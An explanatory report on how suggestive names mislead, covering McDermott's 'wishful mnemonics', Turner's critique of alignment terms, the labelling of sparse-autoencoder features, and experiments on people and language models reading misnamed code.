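# When the names of program parts and neural-network features mislead

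## What a name claims about a part of a system

Programmers name the pieces of the software they write, and researchers who study neural networks name the pieces they find inside them. A name of either sort is a label: a word or phrase, attached to a part of a system, that suggests what the part does. The suggestion can be wrong. Here is an invented function in the programming language Python:

```
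def is_valid_email(text):
    return "@" in text
```

A function is a piece of code that takes some input and returns a result. The function `is_valid_email` returns True if the text contains an "@" anywhere, and False otherwise. It accepts `ana@example.com`, but it also accepts `@@@` and `lunch @ noon?`. A programmer who sees the line `if is_valid_email(address)` in another file will probably assume that the function also checks for a domain and for stray spaces, which it doesn't.

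A programmer could change the name everywhere to `contains_at_sign`, or to `G0034`, a deliberately meaningless name of the kind the AI researcher Drew McDermott recommended in 1976, and the program would behave exactly as before. (Some programs look up functions by name while they run, but then only the spelling has to match.) In many languages, a compiler translates the source code people write into lower-level instructions, and the names are often lost in the process. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) lists the loss of variable names, function names and comments among the reasons compiled programs are hard to turn back into readable code.

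People depend on names far more. An identifier is the name of a variable (which holds a value), a function, a class (which bundles data with functions that work on it) or a method (a function belonging to a class). *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that identifiers make up about a third of the tokens (separate words and symbols) in large open-source projects, and about two thirds of the characters. It adds that names are sometimes the only documentation. A reader then has little choice but to believe them. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) notes that misleading names can produce false first interpretations.

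### Networks, neurons and features

A neural network is also a program, but nobody writes out its working steps. It consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to give its activation. An automatic training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A language model is a network that outputs a score for every token (here a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text.

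Labelling a language model's neurons one at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the model encodes more distinctions than it has dimensions, so it spreads each distinction over many neurons and the patterns overlap. Analysts therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that analysts treat as standing for something. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds "feature" applied to single neurons, directions and components of circuits, with different assumptions in each case about what makes a unit interpretable.

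A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that proposes such features. It rewrites a model's activity at some point as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary:

activity ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength on the current input. Nearly all the z values are zero. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild the activity accurately from few non-zero terms. This objective doesn't require a direction to mean anything to a person, and it doesn't guarantee one feature per concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two true features that always occur together in the data.

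To find out what a feature does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation they remove or zero a component (here they set the feature's z to zero), run the rest of the model and look for changes in the output. In steering they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity. In the best-known demonstration, which Grindrod retells, researchers at the AI company Anthropic steered the model Claude along a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature until it talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. Such steering usually takes the feature to levels it would not normally reach, and it often makes the model produce nonsense. Roughly, ablation gives evidence about whether the model needs the feature for some behaviour, and steering about whether the feature is enough to produce it.

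### Where labels come from

Some labels record what the designer meant a part to do. The programmer who wrote `is_valid_email` may have planned a full check and stopped at a placeholder. Feitelson and colleagues gave students and professional developers short scenarios and asked them to name variables and functions without writing the program, so the names could only reflect what participants expected the code to do. Across 47 naming tasks, the median probability that two people chose the same name was 6.9%. The wording of the scenario also affected the names. When an English description of a credit-card scheme used the word "benefit", almost everyone put "benefit" in the name, while people who read a Hebrew version also used "treat", "gift" and "bonus". Still, most developers understood a given name once someone had chosen it. So names convey intentions fairly well, but the finished code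 may not carry those intentions out.

The gap can be wider in neural networks, because training, not the designer, determines what each part does. In a "mixture-of-experts" language model, designers divide layers into sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), the usual aim is to divide work by subject, but recent analyses show that routing only weakly follows human subject areas. *RouterInterp* (2026) tested this on a large text collection with subsets from different sources. If experts specialised by subject, most of them should receive almost none of a given subset, and a few should receive many times its share of the whole collection. Instead, most expert-subset pairs were at or below that share, with little spread.

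The name "expert" is still partly right, because experts do specialise in some way, but it gives little idea of how. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one expert that handles patent and legal citations, although it concludes that experts mostly perform narrow operations. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines the neurons inside the experts and finds that, for every domain, that domain's neurons are over-represented in some experts.

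An inherited label is a name carried over from earlier code, an earlier study or another field without being checked again. It may have been accurate once. Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021), in *A Context-based Automated Approach for Method Name Consistency Checking and Suggestion*, distinguish between methods that have misleading names when first written and methods whose code later changes while their names stay the same. In one of their examples, from Apache Storm, an open-source system for processing data streams, a method that declared how to group a stream was called `declareStream` until a developer renamed it `declareGrouping`.

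People also reuse labels from one neural network in another. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, wanted to check Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet but could not inspect that model's internals. They used the public model Llama 3.1 instead and explicitly assumed "universality", the idea that similar features turn up in different models. Anyone who applies a feature's label from one model to another makes the same assumption, whether or not they state it.

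The last source of names is an analyst's reading of the finished system. SAE features start out without names. According to *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), analysts usually inspect the passages that activate a feature most strongly (its top-activating contexts) or run an automated procedure in which a language model writes the label. Such a label is written after the behaviour it describes, but several descriptions can fit the same few passages, and the analyst may pick the wrong one. Grindrod discusses a feature that responds to the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* about growing grim about the mouth. Its automatic label describes physical actions and states "involving force or effort". But the passages that activate it most strongly include "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", which take hardly any effort, and Grindrod suggests that the feature responds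 to verbs that go with body parts.

A label can also imply more than the evidence for it supports. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) observes that a label naming some content implicitly predicts that the feature will respond to that content however it is written, including in another language or script. An analyst who has read only English passages has not tested that prediction.

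### Inputs and effects

The label "dogs" on a feature could mean that text about dogs activates the feature, which is a claim about inputs, or that the feature makes the model write about dogs, which is a claim about effects. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a programmer repairs `is_valid_email` so that it recognises valid addresses perfectly, but no other line of the program uses the result. The claim about inputs is now true, but deleting the function would not change what the program does with an address.

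An SAE uses separate weights for the two sides of a feature. One set reads the model's activity and determines whether the feature switches on, and another holds the direction the feature writes back. Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that either side may be interpretable on its own.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Google's Gemma-2 models. For each feature, the researchers list the 20 tokens that its written direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score measures how far the model's predictions move towards the listed tokens when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt. One feature, whose list begins with variants of "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost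 zero. When the researchers steered with it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, whose list begins with variants of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. The label "hair" describes what this feature promotes much better than it describes the words that activate it. In samples of 100 features per layer, few features scored high on both measures.

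An accurate label sometimes has to describe both the inputs a feature responds to and its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance, and that pushes the output towards "war". Together, these suggest trade wars and bidding wars. An analyst who looked only at the inputs would have written "business competition", and one who looked only at the outputs might have reported a feature for armed conflict.

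Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. This standard is demanding, and the second condition is especially hard to apply because the effect of a manipulation can change with the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few features had one consistent effect. This makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, since the word it promotes depends on the prompt. A label for such a feature has to describe the copying operation instead of a particular word.

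### Scoring a claim about inputs

Researchers can quantify a claim about inputs by counting. In an invented example, a feature labelled "dogs" fires (is active at all) on 100 passages in a collection of 10,000. Of those 100, 80 are about dogs. The whole collection contains 400 passages about dogs.

| | About dogs | Not about dogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Feature silent | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
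| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the label, which is 80 / 100 = 0.8. Recall is the share of the passages fitting the label on which the feature fires, which is 80 / 400 = 0.2. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.32 here. F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision alone does not give a label a high F1. Accuracy would be a bad substitute because most passages have nothing to do with dogs. The feature agrees with the label on 9,660 of the 10,000 passages, or 96.6%, but a feature that never fired would reach 96%.

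Suppose an analyst reads the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly and all 20 are about dogs, so the label looks perfect. The analyst would eventually find the 20 passages that are not about dogs by reading further down the list. The 320 dog passages on which the feature does not fire would still be missing, because the list includes only passages that activate it. To find them, the analyst has to start from the label, collect passages about dogs from another source and check whether the feature fires on each one.

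Recall may be low because the label is too broad. If the 80 passages all concern dog shows, and the collection contains 90 such passages, then labeling the same feature "dog shows" keeps the precision at 0.8 but gives a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.84.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make the point with six pictures of animals and a neuron that is active only on the pets among them. A check of the active pictures alone gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". They then tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct concept's positive labels, or by adding as many false ones, to see whether the score dropped as it should. F1 was one of only five that passed. (They swap the terms: their "recall" is precision here and the reverse, which leaves F1 unchanged.)

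A minority of real features do show the pattern. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. The sample may make SAEs look better than they are, because the researchers had already excluded rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened versions of the original passages.

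Even a perfect F1 would not test the claim about effects, because every number in the table depends only on when the feature fires. Two models could each have a "dogs" feature that fires on exactly the same 100 passages. In one, later layers use the feature to choose the next word, while in the other, every later weight applied to it is zero. Both features would score 0.32, and only ablation or steering would distinguish them.

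## The argument that a suggestive name assumes what has to be shown

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) gave the name "wishful mnemonics" to labels that express what a programmer hopes a program will do. He was criticising his own field and took some of his examples from his own work. He began with a naming habit that he thought was good.

### From payroll to understanding

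In ordinary programming, McDermott writes, it is "liberating and enlightening" to refer to parts of a program by their purposes. The structured programming movement of the time encouraged people to write the top level of a program entirely in terms of purposes, and only then to pick one of the many possible ways of carrying each purpose out. An invented payroll program might begin like this:

```
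for employee in staff:
    gross = compute_gross_pay(employee)
    net = deduct_tax(gross)
    print_payslip(employee, net)
```

A programmer can write these lines before any of the three functions exists. The names then describe missing code, but anyone can check them once the code is written. The tax authority publishes its rules, so a colleague can work out the tax on a few salaries by hand and compare the results with what `deduct_tax` returns.

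AI researchers took over the habit for words such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott argues that their situation is different, because a researcher writing an "understanding" program hopes to come closer to the first program that understands at all, and has not found a better way to do a well-understood task. Nobody has published rules for understanding, so a colleague has nothing to compare the program with. A researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND is therefore begging the question, or assuming what needs to be proved. McDermott adds "until proven innocent", which allows that a program may deserve the name but puts the burden of proof on whoever chose it.

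He also claims that the researcher may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". Typing GOAL gives a programmer a feeling of enormous power, which McDermott calls an illusion. This psychological claim is separate from the logical one. A careful researcher could call a loop UNDERSTAND for years without ever believing that it understands anything, and the name would still be no evidence that it does.

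McDermott supports the psychological claim with examples, not measurements. He had helped design Conniver, an AI programming language whose designers called multiple databases "contexts". He later thought this name "dumb" because it implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy. He also thought the grand name of the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program that solved puzzles, had caused needless excitement, and he proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

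### Renaming as a test

McDermott's remedy is to call the main loop G0034 and then try to convince oneself, or anyone else, that G0034 implements some part of understanding. (Lisp, the language most AI researchers used at the time, has a function called gensym that makes up meaningless symbols of this kind.)

Suppose the loop stores concepts as nodes in a network, with links between related ones. Given two words, it searches outwards from both until the searches meet. If the loop is called UNDERSTAND, a reader may well take a path from "plant" to "water" as a small act of understanding. With a name like G0034, the researcher has to describe the search and then argue separately that it is part of understanding. McDermott would also accept a name that describes the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. That name makes it easier to see and dispute the researcher's theory that finding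 intersections in a network of nodes constitutes understanding.

McDermott applied a second version of the test to stored facts. AI programs of the period recorded the fact that happiness is a state of mind as something like IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). He advised programmers to put meaningless symbols "in key places" and see whether they still admired the system. He thought that IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), with STATE-OF-MIND replaced by a meaningless symbol, "looks much more dubious".

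In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replaces every name at once with an arbitrary symbol. Nobody who reads the result, G1071(G1072, G1073), can tell whether it concerns happiness, apples or hamburgers. "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back," he writes. He compares this to a program that does arithmetic by looking up stored entries such as Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen. If someone deletes an entry, the program cannot regenerate it, so a person has to type it back in.

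When code does some work, a reader can work out a name for it from the code itself. If `is_valid_email`, the function from the start of this report, were renamed G0035, a reader would still see the line `return "@" in text`. The reader could then name the function `contains_at_sign`, which would be more accurate than the original name.

Yudkowsky's version is too strict for some systems, though. The weights of a neural network carry no English names, and a person who reads through them learns almost nothing, yet the network may translate a letter well. So when a reader cannot recover a meaning from the symbols, there may be none to find, or the reader may not know how to find it. Looking at what the symbols are connected to helps tell these cases apart. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about beliefs, which experience connects to other knowledge, the senses and action.

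Each SAE feature starts out as a bare number, much like the G0034 in McDermott's advice. His test still applies, but the analyst who labels the feature has to pass it, with evidence that would persuade someone who had seen only the number.

### From program names to the field's vocabulary

Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Dreams of AI Design*, concerns people who believe they have designed a mind. The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, summarises its target as the error of reading meaning into nonsense because the nonsense has suggestive names. A commenter on Turner's post compares the error to confusing the variable name `five` with the value 5. (A programmer can write `five = 6`, and every later sum will use 6.)

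The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended McDermott's complaint from names inside programs to the words people use about programs. One of her examples was "learning". She argued that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to use what it had learned in different contexts. Machines often could not, and the subfield of transfer learning was working on the problem. She also quoted an IBM executive who said that Watson, the company's question-answering system, could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. David Silver of Google DeepMind said that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "thought it would win" only towards the end of one match.

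One could reply that these words are shorthand, and that IBM's scientists know Watson does not read as people do. Mitchell answers that the public and journalists may not know this, and that shorthand can unconsciously shape how experts think too. She gives no experiment to support the claim about experts. A summary of one of her talks in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) describes how she thinks shorthand can have this effect. Someone says that a program that extracts information from texts is "reading", and then comes to believe, without looking closely, that the program's activity is much like human reading. Mitchell considers analogy central to intelligence, so she objects only to accepting the similarity without examining it.

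Her best evidence concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare systems. Two of the most cited in 2021 were the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The best programs outscored the people researchers had tested, who were typically paid online workers. Headlines followed, including "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". According to Mitchell, the benchmarks tested only limited versions of these skills, and programs could score well on many of them by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions. The headlines closely echo the benchmarks' names. This suggests, but does not show, that the misleading names caused the false belief, since a journalist might also have exaggerated the result of a test with a dull name.

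Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described a related practice, which they call suggestive definition, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Researchers coin a technical term whose everyday meaning has connotations they never argue for, such as "curiosity" or "fear" for parts of a training method. The problem persists because later papers must either repeat the term or replace it, and both can confuse readers.

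### Turner's list and the replies to it

Turner applied the argument to his own community, the researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Many of the terms he objects to come from reinforcement learning, in which a network produces actions and a procedure scores them with a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.

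| Term | What it suggests, according to Turner | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Something the system finds attractive when it decides | A number that determines how training changes the weights |
| Agent | Something with a will of its own | The network in training |
| Objective | Something that strongly controls the system's choices | A formula that scores the network during training |
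| Discount rate | A factor the system will apply when it grades its own plans | A factor that makes later rewards count for less in training |

His list also includes "attention", "power-seeking", "utility", "optimal", "training" and "learning". A later version, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, adds "reasoning" models and "hallucination".

The phrase "the agent maximises reward" can lead someone to skip a step in an argument because it has two meanings. It may mean that training pushes the network towards behaviour that earns high reward, which describes the algorithm. It may also mean that the finished network tries to get reward, which is a prediction about what the network has learned and would need a different experiment to test. One commenter asked why the language lacks separate words for the two. Turner thinks that reward shapes the AI but that the AI probably won't pursue reward.

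Turner also made a much bigger claim, that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to word games. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that most people agree the terms are suggestive, but that this is little evidence about whether the case for risk depends on them. The two then disagreed about an argument by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk. Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out specific long-term goals that an AI might adopt. Greenblatt said that replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" would not weaken the argument.

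In effect they were applying McDermott's test to an argument instead of a program, and they got opposite results. The test still helps locate the disagreement, since each of them has to say which step would fail after the substitution. Turner said in the comments that he had not meant the post to support the bigger claim, and the later version omits that claim.

Another commenter wanted people to criticize bad arguments, not word choices. He uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average over a probability distribution, and he did not want to have to prove this every time he used the word. He suggested that if someone's terminology leads to a bad inference, a critic can spell out what the terms mean and point to the bad step. Turner answered that he generally does wait for a mistake. He had repeatedly noticed words he thought were bad, talked with the people who used them, and found errors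 that matched what the words suggested. He estimated that he himself had lost about 3,000 hours to the problem. But he already expected to find errors when he had those conversations, and he did not count the people who used the same words and reasoned well. One researcher who shared much of his worry had seen the confusion mostly among newcomers, and much less among senior researchers and people who had worked a lot with real models.

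### How well the premises hold up

McDermott draws too sharp a contrast between ordinary programs and AI programs. Published standards define a valid email address, yet the name `is_valid_email` still misleads readers. The standards do let programmers settle a disagreement about the function by looking up the rules and trying some addresses, whereas researchers who disagree about UNDERSTAND may not even agree on what to try.

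This is a problem for the G0034 test, because McDermott asks the researcher to convince somebody but doesn't say what should count as convincing. If nobody can specify understanding, whether G0034 passes will depend on how easily the listener is impressed rather than on what the program does. To get a result that others can accept, the researcher first has to replace "understanding" with narrower claims, for example that the program can answer questions about a story when the story doesn't state the answers. A label like "dogs" on a feature is easier to test, because people mostly agree on which passages are about dogs and can count how often the feature fires on them.

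Meaningless names also have drawbacks. McDermott admits that names describing purposes help programmers, which may be why he asks for meaningless symbols only in key places. Experiments on readers of renamed code have since measured how much descriptive names help. Replacing words in speech and thought also takes effort. Turner suggests thinking of "optimal" as "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", and he believes that such phrases soon compress into single concepts. Several commenters doubted this, and one pointed out that long phrases use up working memory needed for thinking.

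When a commenter suggested "converged" as a shorter substitute, Turner objected that the word had its own connotation, making the optimal result sound inevitable. The commenter replied that the mathematical definition of convergence only requires approaching some limit, which need not be unique or the best available, and Turner agreed.

An easier check is to keep the familiar word and follow the argument through one example. If somebody says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world", a listener can ask for an example, and may hear about a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. The listener can then ask whether anything like current AI "wants" things in that sense. But another commenter found that many supposedly concrete examples introduce more suggestive terms, as this one does with "wants".

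Some researchers use a name as a hypothesis. Biologists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and the word helped them investigate. Similarly, a researcher could write UNDERSTAND above a loop to record what the loop is supposed to achieve. One commenter came to value vague terms because they hold information that people would otherwise lose. The researcher begs the question only by treating the label as a finding. McDermott's point still holds as a practical warning, because a name in source code looks the same before and after anyone has tested it. A researcher who means the name as a hypothesis has to say so somewhere else, along with what result would count against it.

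Renaming can also show only that a claim lacks support, not that it is false. Suppose a program really does understand stories, and its author calls the main loop G0034. A sceptic who reads only that name has no reason to think the program understands anything, but it still does. The new name has only removed a bad reason for believing so. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who recommended McDermott's paper 33 years after it appeared, claims more than the argument about names supports when he writes that a program will never do what such a name describes, "certainly not in the way a human does".

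A modest name needs evidence too. NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER may describe the loop correctly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the loop only finds intersections, which is a further claim. Turner's list includes a modern example that sounds cautious, "LLMs are predictors", where LLM is short for large language model. He complains that people go on to argue from it that such a model only predicts human values and does not act on them. "Predictor" describes how the model was trained, and a model trained to predict text might still act on values when someone uses it. Technical phrasing, as in Turner's own long substitutes, can also make an open question look settled. One of them defines "optimal" by reference to a system's "imputed beliefs", and another reply to Turner asked what a belief is and how anyone would know that they had imputed one correctly.

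What people already think about AI also affects which names seem too grand to them. A commenter noted that optimists about AI risk will see the suggestive terms as pushing people towards a wrong conclusion, while pessimists may find many of the same connotations helpful. Appealing to neutral language cannot settle that disagreement, because the two sides will disagree about which words are neutral.

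Finally, a label can become accurate as the systems it describes change. McDermott joked that if people had called mechanical translation "word-by-word text manipulation", its researchers might still be getting government money. That name may have been fair to the programs he had in mind, but it would be false of the systems of 2026. They translate whole documents and routinely choose a word because of something several sentences earlier, so "translation" is now an accurate label for their work.

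The same may be true of words that Mitchell thought unjustified in 2021. Her standard for "learning" was the ability to use what one has learned in different contexts, and researchers can apply that standard to a current model and get a different answer. One participant in the discussion of Turner's post already thought it obvious that AI agents were "well described as pursuing goals", though rather stupidly, because they follow instructions in ordinary language. Whether he was right depends on how the agents behave, such as whether they try another route when the first one fails. McDermott's argument gives researchers a reason to run that kind of test but does not predict the result.

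A word that fits a whole system may still be wrong for one of its parts. Suppose everyone agrees that a language model understands contracts, and an analyst labels one of its features "contract understanding". The analyst still has to show that the label fits the feature. The feature might respond only to the word "hereby", and the model might understand contracts just as well without it.

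## Experiments with people and language models reading misnamed code

McDermott gave examples but no measurements to support his claim that suggestive names mislead people. Software is a good place to test the claim because an experimenter can change the names in a program without changing its behaviour. The experimenter shows the original program to one group of readers and a renamed version to another, and asks both groups what the program does. If the groups are otherwise alike, the names must account for any difference between their answers.

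If readers do worse when `a` and `b` replace a program's original names, the originals carried useful information, and if they do better, the originals hindered them. An experimenter can also substitute names from a different program and see whether readers start describing that program instead.

### What good names are worth

The idea that names set up expectations is an old one in the study of programmers. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), proposed that experts know a stock of "plans", which are stereotyped fragments of programs, along with conventions for putting them together. This invented fragment breaks one such convention:

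```
max = numbers[0]
for n in numbers:
    if n < max:
        max = n
```

An experienced programmer will recognise the familiar loop and, seeing the name `max`, may conclude that the code finds the largest number, but the `<` sign makes it find the smallest. A beginner who knows neither the plan nor the convention has to work through the lines, and might do better. Soloway and Ehrlich's two studies supported their proposal, but their conventions also cover how the fragments fit together, so the studies do not isolate the effect of names.

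Later experiments changed only the names. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), asked 72 professional developers to find mistakes in 15-line C# functions. Each developer saw some functions with full words as names (`request`), some with abbreviations (`rqs`) and some with single letters. The developers worked about 19% faster with full words than with either short form. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters.

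One of their examples suggests how words help. A login function compares the password someone typed with the stored username instead of the stored password. With words as names, the comparison reads `password == user`, which looks wrong at once, whereas with letters it reads `p == u1`, and the reader has to trace where each value came from. The words record what the programmer meant, so the reader can see that the code doesn't match it.

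The 19% applies only to people who found the mistakes, because Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed three times on a function. The researchers also wrote all the functions themselves and used accurate names. Experience may also matter. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports that experienced programmers clearly benefited from descriptive names of several words, such as `notConverted` instead of `input`, but novices did not.

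### Six methods from working software

Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), studied names that programmers had chosen for real software. They took six methods of 15 to 30 lines from popular Java libraries and replaced each method's own name with `xxx` in every version. Nine professional developers at one Israeli company tried to work out what the methods did, thinking aloud as they read.

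Some readers had all the original variable names from the start. Others began with single letters, and the experimenter then revealed the original names in two steps, in random order. One step revealed the names of the parameters, which receive a method's input, and the other revealed those of the local variables, which the method uses internally. Readers moved on when they were satisfied with an answer or after ten minutes. The experimenter timed them until they gave the right answer, and by then many who began with letters had seen some of the original names. They would probably have taken longer with letters alone.

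| Method | Original names from the start | Letters first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes | Significantly faster with original names |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes | Significantly faster with original names |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes | Significantly faster with original names |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes | No significant difference |
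| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 minutes | 8–12 minutes | Two of four readers wrong with original names |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | One reader gave up after 21 minutes | About the same time | One further reader wrong with original names |

The method `reverse` shows how a good name can direct attention. It reverses part of an array (a numbered list of values), stopping just before the end position. Everyone who began with letters in place of names missed this, although a `- 1` in the code reveals it. One reader noticed the `- 1` but misjudged it, and understood only when the experimenter showed them the parameter's name, `endIndexExclusive`.

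The names had the opposite effect in `replaceChars`. The method takes a text and two strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and replaces each character in the text that appears in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`. Given the text "cold", with "cd" as `searchChars` and "bt" as `replaceChars`, it changes c to b and d to t and returns "bolt". An ordinary find-and-replace would look for "cd" as a unit, fail to find it and return "cold".

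Three of the four readers who saw the original names said within a few minutes that the parameters made the method's purpose clear. They took it for an ordinary find-and-replace and thought they only had to confirm this. One changed his mind after reading further, and the other two kept the wrong answer.

Both names are accurate. The parameter `searchChars` holds characters to search for, but the program declares it as a String, Java's type for text, and people usually search for a string as a whole. Avidan and Feitelson also suspect that "chars" and "string" can look like synonyms to non-native English speakers. Some participants suggested declaring the parameter as an array of characters, which would have removed the conflict.

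Everyone who began with letters in place of names got `replaceChars` right, but only after the experimenter had revealed the first set of real names. Words in those names had misled two readers who saw them from the start, but did not mislead people who had already spent several minutes on the code. With only about four readers in each group, this could be luck. Working through the code first may also help people judge what a name can mean.

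The names in `abbreviateMiddle` are worse. The method shortens a text by replacing the middle with something like "...". One variable, `targetSting` (the original programmer's typo), sounds like a piece of text but holds the number of characters of the original to keep. Avidan and Feitelson suggest `lengthToCopy` instead. Participants also asked what a parameter called just `length` was the length of. All the readers who began with letters instead of names eventually explained the method correctly.

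Avidan and Feitelson did not choose these methods for their bad names, and did not realise at first how bad some of the names were. Half of the methods had problematic names, which they take as a warning that such names are probably not uncommon. However, they had left out methods whose purpose was easy to guess, which may have biased the selection towards poor names.

### Effort and bugs found

Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load* (2020), deliberately put misleading names in Java code. They planted a one-line bug in each of three methods and prepared several versions of each method, including a normal one, a badly formatted one and one whose names misdescribed the code in ways listed in a published catalogue. In one misnamed version, the method returned a value, although its name began with `set`,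 which by convention means that a method stores one. A variable that held many strings had the singular name `potentialString`.

Twenty-five students looked for the bugs while wearing a headband that shines near-infrared light into the forehead. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device gives a rough measure of how hard the front of the brain is working. An eye tracker recorded which word each student was looking at.

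The measure of effort rose significantly with the mismatches but not with bad formatting. It was highest while students looked at the mismatched parts, but it also rose while they looked at the rest of the code. Students found the bug in 13 of 17 attempts on the normal versions, taking 3 minutes 21 seconds on average, and in 13 of 20 attempts on the mismatched versions, taking 5 minutes 13 seconds on average. In groups this small, the difference in bugs found could easily be due to chance.

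It is also unclear how much of this came from names, because Fakhoury and colleagues altered the comments too. One comment said that a method finds the last position of something, when it actually finds the first. Six students complained about a comment that described a condition the code never checks, and only three complained about a plural name for a single value. Complaints may understate the effect of names, though. One student noticed a plural name only when a researcher pointed it out, and then realised it had caused confusion throughout the task.

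When Fakhoury and colleagues combined mismatches with bad formatting, students found the bug in only 8 of 18 attempts, yet the brain measure of effort was not significantly higher than on normal code. The researchers suggest that people who cannot follow the code do not show the extra effort. If so, a low reading could mean either that the code is easy or that the reader is lost. Fifteen of the 25 students came from an earlier run that Fakhoury, Ma and Arnaoudova had already reported in *The Effect of Poor Source Code Lexicon and Readability on Developers' Cognitive Load* (2018), so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

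### Renaming code for language models

Experimenters can test a language model on thousands of renamed programs, more than any group of professional programmers would agree to read. Models are also likely to rely on names, because they learn about code from large collections of existing programs, where names are often a good guide to behaviour.

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) give an example of a variable name misleading a model. They gave the model the body of a function that sorts an array called `arr`, and it correctly predicted "sort" as the function's name. When they changed `arr` to `f`, it predicted "open". Java functions that open files often call the file `f`, and Gao and colleagues think the model had learned this association. But names also help the model, since replacing them all with placeholders such as `VAR_0` lowered F1 on the naming task by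 13% for Java and 30% for Python.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, built a more systematic test called Face/Off. Besides the original program, it uses three renamed versions:

- *Similar* names have a related meaning, so `numbers` might become `values`.
- *Anonymous* names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
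- *Confusing* names come from an unrelated program, the donor. The donor's function name replaces the function name, and its variable names replace the others in order of appearance.

Shen and colleagues renamed only things that the code sample defines, because renaming an outside function such as `sum` would make the program call something else or fail. Names like `sum` therefore remain as clues even in the anonymous version. In an additional test, the researchers moved these outside names away from the lines that use them, and each model lost another two to four percentage points when judging whether descriptions fitted the code.

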